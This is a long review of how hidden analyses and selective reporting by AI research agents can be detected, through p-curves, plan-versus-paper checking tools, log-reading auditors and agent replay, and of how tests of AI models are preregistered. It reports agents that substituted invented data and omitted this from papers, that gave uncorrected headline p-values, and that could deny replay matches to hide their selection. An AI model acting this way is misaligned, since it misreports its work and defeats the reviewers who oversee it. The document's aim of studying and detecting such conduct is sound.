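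NeuroClaimBench already contains most of what researchers would need for a randomised comparison of agents that freeze a plan and agents that don't. In 42 of its controls, the diagnoses are shuffled, so any effect an agent reports is false. Researchers would have to give the agents the questions and data without the ready-made plans, and apply the same rule for accepting results to both groups. They would also need data with a known real effect, because an agent that reported no effects would score perfectly on the shuffled diagnoses.

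## Detecting analyses that were tried but not reported

If nothing forced an agent to follow its plan, or if the operator controlled the software that enforced it, a reviewer has to look for unreported analyses after the work is finished. The chance of finding them depends on what the operator hands over. A finished paper reveals very little, and a registered plan helps mainly when the paper departs from it. Logs and code help more. A reviewer with a working copy of the agent can also measure how strongly the results influenced its choice of analysis.

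### With only the paper

Selective reporting leaves statistical signs in the distribution of p-values. If there is no effect and every analysis is reported, p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so 20% of the significant ones (those below 0.05) fall below 0.01 and another 20% fall between 0.04 and 0.05. If the effect is real and the study has an 80% chance of detecting it, about 74% of the significant ones fall below 0.01 and only 3% fall between 0.04 and 0.05.

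In 2014, Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, who also launched AsPredicted, introduced a test for unreported analyses called the p-curve. It plots the distribution of significant p-values from a set of studies. A curve that is highest near zero suggests real effects, and a flat one suggests none. If the curve rises towards 0.05, researchers probably kept trying analyses until one fell below it.

An agent's unreported analyses can also show up in the distribution of its reported p-values. When Gunsilius and colleagues reran an agent about 3,000 times on subsamples of the minimum-wage data, the reported p-values bunched just below 0.05, mostly because the agent had searched through other specifications, including other measures of employment.

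A reviewer with one paper usually has only one main p-value, and a p-curve needs several. If that value is 0.045, the reviewer has a reason to want a replication. But an honest test can sometimes produce such a value whether or not the effect is real, so the reviewer can't tell whether anyone tried several analyses to find a significant result.

A long search can even make a p-curve look like evidence of real effects. Suppose that in each study an agent runs 100 independent tests of effects that don't exist and reports only the smallest p-value. It will get a significant result in 99% of studies, and 64% of those significant p-values will be below 0.01, not far from the 74% for well-powered studies of real effects. An agent can easily run 100 tests for one paper, which few people would do.

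### With the paper and the plan

Human reviewers can compare a paper with its registered plan, but they seldom do, partly because it is tedious. Software can now do much of the work. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool for this. The user supplies the plan and the paper and chooses which items to compare, such as the sample size or the primary outcome. The software splits both documents into short passages and finds the most relevant ones for each item. A language model then gives one of three verdicts ("deviation", "no deviation" or "insufficient evidence") and cites the passages behind it. By default, the model judges each item in a separate call, so that a mistake about the hypotheses doesn't influence its verdict on the analysis.

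Cummins and colleagues illustrate the output with an invented diabetes trial and 11 items. RegCheck reports three deviations:

- The plan excluded patients whose kidney function was below 30 on a standard measure, but the paper excluded those below 45.
- The planned primary outcome was the average change in a measure of blood sugar, and the paper instead reports the share of patients who got below a cut-off.
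- The trial enrolled 212 patients instead of 300, which the paper discloses and attributes to slow recruitment.

The tool gives all three the same label, so a person still has to recognise that the changed outcome is much more suspicious than the disclosed shortfall. The plan also listed body weight as a secondary outcome. The tool found nothing about it in the paper and returned "insufficient evidence", because the result might be in a supplement. A reviewer looking for unreported analyses should follow up body weight first, since the authors may have measured it and left it out.

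RegCheck's accuracy has not yet been measured, but a formal evaluation is under way. Cummins and colleagues say that in their own testing it was generally very accurate and often caught deviations that team members had missed, but they advise users to verify everything in the meantime. The evaluation is difficult because people disagree about what counts as a deviation, so the team will examine whether RegCheck agrees with human raters as often as the raters agree with each other. They also plan to test it on artificial papers with planted inconsistencies.

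The best accuracy figures come from an easier task, comparing two versions of the same ClinicalTrials.gov entry. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (Ying, Ninan and colleagues, 2026) compared the original registration with the latest version with posted results. In a sample of 150 trials, human raters found that 20% of the registered outcomes were missing from the latest version and 34% of the outcomes in the latest version were new. The automated system identified 96% of the missing outcomes and 98% of the added ones, at a cost of $0.13 to $1.80 per trial depending on the model.

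For outcomes that appeared in both versions, the system caught 97% of the changes, and 95% of the changes it reported were real. The 95% is less impressive given that about 84% of these outcomes had changed in some way, so a program that flagged every one would have been right 84% of the time. Together, these figures imply that the system wrongly flagged roughly a quarter of the unchanged outcomes. Many of the real changes were harmless because investigators had only made a vague definition more complete.

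Comparing a registry entry with a paper is harder because papers describe outcomes in free prose. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether small open models could tell if a registered outcome and a reported one were the same. The best single model had an F1 score of 0.75, and a majority vote of three models reached 0.78. F1 combines the share of true matches a model finds with the share of its claimed matches that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Larger models would probably do better. Scienceverse, a project that builds tools for checking papers, makes a narrower comparison between planned and achieved sample sizes.

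Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, accepts that automated checks can help reviewers but objects to using them to filter out bad science. The theory behind signals such as preregistration is still contested or incomplete, so a check can reject good papers and pass bad ones. Passing bad papers is a serious problem for detecting hidden analyses, since an agent that files its plan after seeing the results will pass any comparison of the plan with the paper.

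### With the logs and code

The most detailed test of what logs add is *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah. They examined two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can each turn a task description into a finished paper. They invented a task for the systems because the underlying language models might have been trained on a public dataset. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether its label is "accept" or "reject". For example, a rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth shape. The systems had to develop a method for predicting the right label.

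The researchers looked for four failures.

One experiment tested whether the systems would choose easy benchmarks. They had to pick four of 20 datasets, which were given random names and listed in random order with a previous best score for each. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty and took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it had the previous scores. Without them, it chose evenly across the levels, with 18% of its choices from the easiest.

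To test whether the systems would train on the test data, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a method that had not seen those labels should not score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. Neither system peeked at the test labels, but The AI Scientist v2 scored over 97% in four of its 20 runs because it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller or invented dataset. It sometimes left this substitution out of the final paper.

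To test whether Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 would report the more flattering of two equally valid accuracy measures, the researchers added errors that made one measure look worse. They found no sign that either system deliberately chose the flattering one. Agent Laboratory was sensitive to the order of the instructions, and in all 20 runs where one particular measure came first, it reported only that measure. The AI Scientist v2 often substituted measures of its own.

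Both systems use an automated judge to decide which experiments to develop further or report, and the judge has access to the test scores. To check for selection of results after the fact, the researchers took 20 projects, each with five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They asked each judge to choose ten times per project. Then they reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and asked again.

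| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8% | 20.5% | 8% | 1% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3% | 15% | 2.5% | 15% |
| 5 (worst) | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

The AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing the lowest-ranked experiment to choosing it about half the time, whereas a judge that ignored test scores would have chosen the same way both times. A test set is supposed to provide one final measurement on fresh data, and a score that helped select the winner will tend to overstate how well the winner works. A human researcher might also distrust a method with excellent training scores and a terrible test score. This failure, at least, looks easy to fix,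 because developers can withhold the test scores until the system has made its choice.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah then checked whether an automated auditor, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find the four failures. For each failure they assembled 200 projects, half with the problem. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them by hand. The auditor judged every project twice, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well.

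| Failure | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Flawed projects caught, before and after | Sound projects wrongly flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67%, 87% | 52%, 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80% | 47%, 83% | 56%, 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49% | 73.5% | 42%, 76% | 44%, 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70% | 32%, 67% | 25%, 27% |
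| Overall | 51.4% | 74% | 47%, 78.3% | 44.3%, 30% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. When it also had the logs and code, it caught twice the share of projects flawed by selection after the fact, but it also flagged slightly more sound projects. The published figures don't separate the effect of the logs from that of the code.

An auditor with these error rates would be hard to use outside an experiment. Suppose one project in ten, instead of one in two, had selectively reported results. Among 1,000 projects, the auditor would flag 67 of the 100 flawed ones and 243 of the 900 sound ones, so nearly four in five flags would be false alarms. A human reviewer could still use the flags to decide where to look first.

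### Later auditors

The systems and the auditor in that experiment date from 2025, and newer models do better on related tasks. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) used auditors built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to read the logs of agents trying to improve scientific machine-learning models. All three reliably caught the most obvious ways of gaming the evaluation, and the study found no evidence that the choice of auditor biased the verdicts. But only five of the test cases had known gaming, and the VeriLoop test, in which Codex found every defect, was also small. Blatant cheating should also be easier to spot than an undisclosed choice between two reasonable regressions. No later study appears to have repeated the comparison between the paper alone and the paper with logs and code.

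The quality of the logs also matters. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research system that keeps structured records of where its results came from. Its developers gave the same auditors 50 claims from their own system, 50 from a rival called Kosmos and 50 from an ordinary coding agent. The auditors were less accurate on the other two systems' records, and the drop was larger for auditors running on OpenAI's Terra and Luna models. The claims differed from system to system, so some of the gap may come from how hard they were to check. Still, weaker auditors plausibly benefit more from orderly records.

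*Beyond the Text* (2026) presents ReAgent, an auditor that looks for the code behind each claim in an agent's paper and runs it. This can expose claims that the code doesn't support. It would be less useful for detecting selective reporting, because a paper that reports one analysis out of twenty can match its code perfectly if the agent has deleted the other nineteen.

The audit scheme in *RIDAR* (2026) is better suited to that problem because it covers unsuccessful and incomplete runs as well as changes to the research plan. It distinguishes between claims that the records contradict, claims about work that left no record at all, and claims that the records neither support nor contradict. It treats a missing record as a sign of fabrication only in the second case, which seems sensible because overstating a conclusion is a different fault from inventing an experiment.

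### Why counting the agent's tests is not enough

Gunsilius and colleagues show why a multiplicity correction based on a count of the analyses doesn't work well for agents that choose their own analyses, even when the reviewer has complete logs.

Researchers simulated a randomised trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. The trial measured nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, after six months and again after 12. The programme affected none of them. The researchers asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 98% of the datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%.

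If the 18 measurements were independent, testing each of them once would produce at least one significant result 60% of the time. Opus's rate is about what a search through the listed outcomes would produce, while Luna must have varied the samples or models as well. Luna's finished programs gave significant results only 4–6% of the time when the researchers ran them on new datasets with no effect, as valid tests should. So the false positives came from using the same data to choose the analysis and to test it.

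The agents were often aware of the problem. Sol, Sonnet and Opus applied a multiplicity correction somewhere in the report for nearly all of their significant findings, with a median of 312 to 378 tests. But they always gave the uncorrected p-value for the headline finding, and they included the corrected value in the report's opening for at most a quarter of the significant findings.

The counts were also unstable. On the minimum-wage data, Sol counted 26 specifications, which raised a p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When the researchers reran it on subsamples of the same data, its counts ranged from 6 to 194. Gelman and Loken's argument implies that the right count would include every analysis the agent might have reported on different data, but the log of a single run doesn't record all of those. CONFIRM's test count has the same limitation when an agent's choices depend on the data.

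### Replaying the agent

Software has one advantage over a human researcher here, which is that a reviewer can reset it and make it do the study again. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how much an agent's choice depended on the result:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports an analysis, its p-value and the code.
2. The reviewer draws many random subsamples of the data and runs the saved code on each. This sorts the subsamples into favourable ones, where the p-value is at least as low as the reported one, and unfavourable ones.
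3. A fresh copy of the agent receives the original prompt and one subsample, and does the whole study again. The reviewer repeats this for many subsamples of both kinds.
4. Each copy states its own model and hypothesis and then judges whether they match the original's.
5. The reviewer compares how often the agent chose the original analysis on favourable and unfavourable subsamples.

If the agent chose the analysis equally often in both groups, the result didn't influence the choice and the p-value can stand. Otherwise the p-value needs a correction, which follows from Bayes' rule. Let u be the reported p-value, and let C mean that the agent chooses this analysis. The reviewer wants to know how often the p-value would be as low as u, among the occasions when the agent chooses the analysis, if there were no real effect:

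Pr(p ≤ u | C) = Pr(p ≤ u) × Pr(C | p ≤ u) / Pr(C)

With no effect, a valid test gives a p-value of u or lower with probability u. The corrected p-value is therefore

u × λ, where λ = Pr(C | p ≤ u) / Pr(C)

The multiplier λ compares the agent's chance of choosing the analysis when the result looks this good with its overall chance of choosing it.

A simple case shows that the formula works. Suppose an agent runs two independent tests and always reports the one with the smaller p-value. Overall, it chooses the first test half the time. When the first test has a p-value of 0.05 or lower, the agent chooses it 97.5% of the time. The multiplier is 0.975/0.5, or 1.95, so a reported p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.0975. This matches the 9.75% false-positive rate in the example of the researcher who tests whichever sex shows the larger gap.

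To calculate λ from reruns, let a be the share of favourable subsamples on which the agent chose the analysis again, and b the share of unfavourable ones. With no effect, a fraction u of datasets would be favourable, so

Pr(C) = u × a + (1 − u) × b

In the think-tank experiment on immigration, the agent reported a p-value of 0.0123. It had 79 favourable and 32 unfavourable matches, each out of 500 reruns, so a = 0.158 and b = 0.064. The agent's overall chance of choosing the analysis was therefore 0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064, or about 0.065. The multiplier is 0.158/0.065, or 2.42, which gives a corrected p-value of about 0.03. The finding is still significant, but the evidence is weaker than the agent reported. If the original p-value had been 0.03 and the two rates the same, the corrected value would have been about 0.07.

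The minimum-wage result was closer to the 0.05 threshold. Correction raised its p-value from 0.025 to 0.043, and the researchers had too few reruns to rule out a corrected value just above 0.05.

### How well the correction works

Gunsilius and colleagues tested the method on GPT-6-Luna with the simulated employment trial and with data from three published economics studies, in which they scrambled or invented the treatment so that it could have no effect. They also created versions of the simulated trial in which the programme did raise employment.

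| Data | Agent's own p-value is significant | Corrected result is significant | A test of the right outcome, fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, no effect | 98% | 5.1% | 5% by design |
| Three published studies, no effect | 97.1% | 5.9% | 5% by design |
| Simulated trial, employment up 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Simulated trial, employment up 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

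The correction removed nearly all the excess false positives, even though the agent selected heavily. The typical multiplier in the simulated trial with no effect was 19. But the last two rows show that letting the agent search makes real effects harder to detect. For the smaller effect, a planned test would have succeeded in 79% of trials, compared with only 50% for the corrected one. This comparison somewhat favors the planned test, because it assumes the operator knew in advance that employment was the outcome to test. Still, an operator who does know this should register the test and avoid the correction.

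Reruns can also show that a model didn't report results selectively on a particular task, but this may not hold for other tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of almost exactly 1 on the minimum-wage data, yet it reported significant effects in 74% of the simulated trials with no real effect.

### What replay assumes and costs

The correction depends on several assumptions. The prompt must be fixed before anyone sees the data, and the agent's tools, settings and underlying model must stay the same. The chosen analysis must have a valid p-value of its own. The observations, or groups of observations such as countries, must be independent, which rules out most time series and maps.

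The agent has to behave similarly on subsamples and on the full data, but a weak pattern that is visible in 46 countries may disappear in 16. If that pattern influenced the agent's original choice, the reruns can understate the selection, and running more of them won't help. The agent must also have a reasonable chance of choosing the same analysis again. In the simulated trial with no effect, 19 of the 99 original analyses never reappeared in the reruns, so the method could not estimate a correction for them and treated their findings as not significant.

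Gunsilius and colleagues call their remaining assumption "trust your agent". It requires that the code does what the agent claims, that the agent describes its analysis accurately, and that the copies judge correctly whether they have chosen the same analysis. An agent that wanted to hide its selection could deny some matches on favourable data, which would shrink the multiplier. It would be safer to have a different model do the matching, as the researchers did for the minimum-wage study, where Sol checked Luna's judgments.

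The immigration example took 1,000 reruns and the minimum-wage example took 3,000. At the $1.68 that Miao and colleagues paid per analysis, these would cost about $1,700 and $5,000. The price depends on the model and the task. The researchers also found that dividing the reruns sensibly between the two groups cut the number needed by a factor of three to five. Rerunning analyses on this scale is affordable for an important claim, but not for every paper from a system that writes hundreds.

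Replay also has a time limit, because companies retire their models. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah had to replace part of The AI Scientist v2 because Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A reviewer who wants to replay a study two years later may no longer have access to the agent.

### What escapes detection

A log misses any search done elsewhere, for instance if an operator runs ten sessions on a private machine and submits only the best one. Replay doesn't need a complete log, because it measures how the agent behaves. But it reproduces only a single session, so it would correct for the agent's selection within that session and miss the operator's choice among the ten.

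Replay can fail completely when a person revises the prompt after seeing results. Suppose an operator gets a disappointing estimate, adds "exclude the outliers" to the instructions and starts again. Every rerun will exclude the outliers, whether or not this improves the estimate, and the multiplier may come out close to 1. The result would then appear to pass the check even though a person had selected it. Gunsilius and colleagues state that their correction doesn't cover this case. If the log includes the operator's messages, they would show the revision.

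A series of choices is hard to detect in a single log when each one is defensible on its own. AI reviewers judged at least 98.5% of Luna's minimum-wage analyses to be methodologically sound. Yet across the reruns, the agent chose each of the main measures of employment between 2 and 12.6 times as often when that measure gave the most significant result. That range also covers the choice of whether to adjust for restaurant chain. Someone reading one log would have seen only a sensible measure. The agent's reasoning might reveal more, but OpenAI's models return only a summary of it.

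Replay can detect such choices if they vary with the data, but it can't detect pre-hacking, in which the agent makes the same convenient choice every time because earlier studies suggest what result the choice will produce. A multiverse analysis could show how much the result depends on that choice.

### Records to ask for

In their checklist for papers about research agents, Ding and colleagues ask for the number of attempts and the rule for selecting among them. They found that this information was reported for 67% of the 24 systems they studied. Reporting the number helps, but a reviewer also needs enough material to check it.

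| Record | What it lets a reviewer check |
|---|---|
| Every plan filed for the dataset, including abandoned ones, with time stamps from an outside service | Whether the operator chose among several plans after seeing results |
| A list of every session run on the question, with the rule for choosing which to report | Whether the paper presents the best of several attempts |
| The full log of commands, outputs and failed runs, kept by software that the agent cannot edit | Which analyses the agent saw before it chose one |
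| The original prompt and every later message from the operator, with times | Whether a person steered the analysis after seeing results |
| Every version of the code that ran, with its random seeds | Whether the reported numbers are reproducible and what changed between versions |
| The raw data, with a record of who opened which files and when | Whether the plan came before access, and whether test or holdout data stayed closed |
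| The exact model version, settings, tools and a copy of the starting workspace | Whether the agent chooses the same analysis when the results look worse |
| A link from each claim in the paper to the run that produced it | Whether the records support the claim, and which runs the paper leaves out |

The list of sessions is the hardest of these to verify, because a list with missing entries looks the same as a complete one. The model's provider has its own usage records for the operator's account, and a reviewer could ask the operator to authorise their release. Those records would reveal unlisted sessions on that account, but not sessions on another account or on a model the operator had downloaded.

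## Registering tests of AI models in advance

Many studies test an AI model, or use one as a measuring instrument, for instance to label thousands of documents. These studies involve choices that rarely arise with human participants. Researchers can set how randomly a model answers, or ask it the same question fifty times without it remembering the earlier attempts. Vaccaro lists 31 ways to adjust such a study until it gives the desired result. The table shows the main choices.

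| Choice | How it can change the result | What a plan should state |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Providers update their models, sometimes without changing the name | The exact version and the date of access |
| Prompt | Small changes in wording or format can change the answers a lot | The full text, including any examples |
| Sampling settings | A higher "temperature" makes answers more random | The settings, random seeds and number of answers per question |
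| Retries | Asking again after a refusal or error gives the model another chance | When to ask again, and how many times |
| Parsing | The program that extracts the answer may misread or discard it | The rules for valid and unreadable answers |
| Grader | A second model that scores the answers may have biases, such as favouring whichever comes first | The grader's version and prompt, and what to do if graders disagree |
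| Compute budget | More text, turns or tool calls can raise the score | The limits for every condition |

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses the other 20. Its score is 60% if refusals count as failures and 75% if the researcher leaves them out. If the researcher asks the refused questions again and gets ten more correct answers, the score is 70%. A reader who sees only one of these scores can't tell whether the researcher decided how to treat refusals before or after seeing the answers.

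### One anchoring test, run 2,430 ways

To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the human tendency to give higher estimates after seeing a high number. The test combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. On the index used, 0 means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below 0, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0.

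A researcher could therefore report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring. They could also report that three models agreed, which would look like a robustness check, but there are 84 ways to pick three models out of nine.

The range probably makes the problem look worse than it is. The highest and lowest of 2,430 results would be far apart even if most agreed, and some of the spread may reflect real differences between models or questions, such as one model anchoring when another doesn't. Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative and takes no position on whether models anchor.

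Vaccaro's registration template covers most of the details in the table. Researchers also use it to disclose their pilot runs: how many prompts they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. This disclosure matters more in tests of models than in tests of people. If a researcher tries 15 prompts on volunteers and one works by luck, it will probably fail with new volunteers. But a prompt that happens to push a particular model towards the expected answer will probably keep doing so whenever the researcher runs that model, and the registered test will succeed.

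### Are cheap experiments worth registering?

Vaccaro answers six objections. The one most specific to AI comes from Horton and colleagues (2023), who used language models in place of people in economic experiments. They accept that registration suits traditional experiments but argue that when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because researchers can search through many versions without anyone noticing. Reviews that reanalyse published studies also cost almost nothing, yet researchers widely endorse registering them in the PROSPERO registry.

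Vaccaro is right that tests of AI models need preregistration. Running all 2,430 anchoring specifications at $1 each would cost $2,430, and a reader of the paper might see only one. But researchers can also easily run a 30-second experiment before registering it. In Vaccaro's template, researchers confirm that they haven't started collecting data and disclose their pilots, but the template provides no way to verify either.

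Open code lets sceptics rerun an AI experiment at little cost and try their own prompts, which they could rarely do with a study of people. Another objection to preregistration is therefore that open code is enough. But somebody has to spend the time, and rerunning the published prompt on the published model will only reproduce a result that the researchers may have selected.

Critics also say that any single registered specification is arbitrary. In response, Vaccaro proposes registering a multiverse analysis across models and prompts, which is practical because the tests cost little to run. The other objections are that registration discourages surprising findings, favours significance tests and is open to manipulation, and these apply to human research as well.

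### Registering now and testing on the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to stop researchers from registering a result they have already seen. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, then register the procedure and a rule for which future models qualify. They run the confirmatory test on the first qualifying model released afterwards. The rule must be precise enough for an outsider to apply, so it might name model families, a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score.

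They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews. The reviews were from 2020, before the public had capable chatbots, so they assumed that none were AI-written. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer in about half the pairs.

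The researchers ran 11 configurations on 20 models. Some configurations used neutral prompts, some used leading ones, and others changed the temperature or gave the model ten items at once. A configuration counted as a successful p-hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. The researchers wanted to know whether a configuration that succeeded on one model would also succeed on the next.

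| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Valid results that crossed the threshold | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
| Of those, failed to cross it on the next model | 17 of 23 (74%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |
| Failures expected if success on one model said nothing about the next | 88% | 76% |

The middle row contains the published results, which Thomas and colleagues present as p-hacks that their protocol would have stopped. The other two rows, which come from counting the entries in the paper's full table of results, change the interpretation.

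In the diary task, 73% of the successful configurations failed on the next model, but about 76% of all results fell short of the threshold anyway. Success on one model therefore told the researcher almost nothing about the next. Many of the 44 successes may have been luck, since a model that guessed at random would reach 53% on 100 pairs about 31% of the time. Only two results reached 59%, which the paper gives as the 5% significance level for this task, and random guessing would have produced about eight. (All the tests used the same 100 pairs, so these comparisons are rough.)

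The diary results are therefore weak evidence that manipulated prompts stop working on a new model, because the prompts may not have been manipulated much. They do show the value of committing to one configuration instead of reporting the best of 11. But if luck was the main problem, the researcher could have got the same protection by registering the configuration and running it on new diaries with the same model.

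The peer-review task is more informative, because every "AI" label there was a mistake by the model. Configurations that crossed the threshold on one model crossed it on the next model 26% of the time, compared with 12% of all results. Choosing a configuration that had already worked roughly doubled the researcher's chance of a false result, though this rests on only six cases, in four of which the model had judged ten reviews at once. Models from different companies evidently share some weaknesses, and waiting for the next release won't remove them.

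Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered it on 25 March 2026, and the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven configurations that had crossed the threshold on the previous model, GPT-5.4, six failed on Grok. This is weak evidence, because about five failures would be expected by chance, given how many of the 11 configurations crossed the threshold on Grok in each task. GPT-5.4 was so new that the registration didn't list it among the pilot models. Using it as the starting point doesn't seem to have raised the failure rate, since starting from GPT-5.3 instead gives five failures out of five.

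The protocol is still useful. It makes registering an already known result much harder, and it requires only a short wait, typically about ten days. In the diary task, it detected real effects about as often as a second measurement on the same model did. When the researchers simulated someone choosing the most promising configuration, p-hacking succeeded at most 40% of the time.

The rule has a serious gap for AI companies. A model released six days after a registration already existed inside the company that made it, although the paper treats the next model as one that doesn't exist yet. The company's own agent might have been able to test that model before registering. For research by AI companies, the rule should probably require a model from a different developer.

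The protocol also does not stop anyone from filing several plans. Four of the six models released after the registration had at least one configuration that crossed a threshold, so a researcher who had secretly registered all 11 configurations could have reported a false result from any of those four models.

The protocol also works better for studies that use a model as an instrument than for tests of a particular model. Regulators who want to know whether one model can help someone make a weapon won't find out by testing the next model, so the new material has to be the test questions. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how language models describe themselves, did something similar by holding back part of its data. It registered 13 expected outcomes, with numerical limits, and then evaluated the test data once. Nine came out exactly as specified, and without the registration,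 readers might never have learned about the four that didn't.

### How researchers register model tests now

The NeurIPS conference held preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, describe both as small, with few submissions compared with the main conference. Gundersen (2021), in *The Case Against Registered Reports*, checked the 20 top-ranked AI journals. Eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data, but none accepted registered reports.

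Part of the reason is that AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, which usually have one deadline and one round of review, while registered reports need two. A conference with several rounds a year could accommodate them, but authors would be under pressure to finish before the last one. Despite the paper's title, Gundersen concludes that there is no good case against registered reports in AI, at least for journals and for studies that test a hypothesis.

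By 2026 several teams were registering their model tests, usually with locks they controlled themselves. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) fixed its predictions, prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts before collecting data, and its software stops if the provider returns a model version other than the registered one. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) identifies the three training runs that came before the plan was final and the ten that came after.

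The evidence for the dates is often weak. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) acknowledges that the time of its freeze is recorded only in a private repository, and *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders can't audit its internal time stamps. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) committed its rules to the repository 18 seconds before starting one run, and drafted the rules for another run after it had started but before reading any of its output. An 18-second gap is enough if nobody had already run the test, but the time stamp can't show whether anyone had.

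#### SlowLab

*SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) tested whether AI agents can plan slow experiments that they cannot undo. Three inexpensive language models each managed four simulated greenhouse compartments for a year at 48 sites and then recommended a way of growing the crop. A conventional optimisation program did the same, and its recommendations were clearly more profitable, but it started from a standard grower's settings, which the language models did not have.

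The software would not start unless 167 files matched their registered hashes and the prompts and model identities also matched. But this check did not cover the preregistration documents. Ding and Feng recorded the hashes of those documents later, from a version of the repository that they had uploaded before the run. The check is therefore good evidence of which code ran, but the evidence for the written plan depends on the repository's history.

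After the first part of the run, the researchers found that their software had passed some inputs in the wrong order, which weakened the optimisation program and a prediction tool that some of the agents had used. They fixed the error under a new lock, reran everything it had affected and reported both sets of results. The correction strengthened their main finding. One model's shortfall grew from a statistically insignificant €1.43 per square metre to a significant €3.99.

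The correction fixed a programming mistake that had roughly doubled the prediction tool's error on separate development data. Such a convenient correction would normally look suspicious, but here the mistake was clear, and readers can also see the original run's results. A lock that forbade changes would have left the paper with results from faulty code.

#### Outside time stamps

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) provides better evidence of dates. The experiments gave an agent six short notes about a business and let it check the sources of two before deciding what to do. One note warned against a particular action, such as offering a discount, but a newer record had withdrawn the warning. Agents seldom checked that note and followed the outdated warning in about three quarters of cases. When the researcher made one of the two checks cover that note, the share of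 decisions that followed the current record rose by 74 percentage points in the first run.

For the first three runs, Nakayashiki obtained an outside time stamp on the hashed plan before the experiment but registered the plan publicly only afterwards. The paper states that this is "not a preregistration". The distinction is useful because someone who keeps a plan private can decide later whether to reveal it.

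For the five later experiments, Nakayashiki deposited the plan on the Open Science Framework before the first model call. One experiment replaced a run in which a scenario contained contradictory dates. It changed only the faulty sentence, and the paper reports both results, 61 points for the original run and 73 for the corrected one. Another tested whether showing the date of the latest record would make agents check the right note. The plan required an improvement clearly above 10 points. The estimated change was −4 points, with a confidence interval from −11 to +3, and the paper reports the result as inconclusive.

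AI assistants helped draft the hypotheses and analysis plans, and they ran the experiments. Nakayashiki approved every plan before the confirmatory runs. Claude was one of the assistants, and several Claude models were among those tested. Fixed rules scored every decision so that no model graded itself or another, which is a sensible precaution when an assistant has helped write the test.

### AI companies, METR and government institutes

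AI companies, independent evaluators and government institutes test models for dangerous capabilities, and the results can affect whether a company releases a model. Many of these tests use a threshold, a score above which the evaluators consider the model dangerous or in need of further testing. If the evaluators set the threshold after seeing the model's score, they can decide whether the model passes.

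The public documents mostly describe intentions. In 2024, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described defining in advance which results would exceed each threshold as a longer-term ambition. The institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute, already used separate tasks for drawing out a model's best performance and for testing it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes setting a pass condition that leaves a safety margin below the dangerous level. If evaluators set such a condition before testing, it serves part of the purpose of a preregistered plan, but they could still change the result by varying the prompts or the number of attempts.

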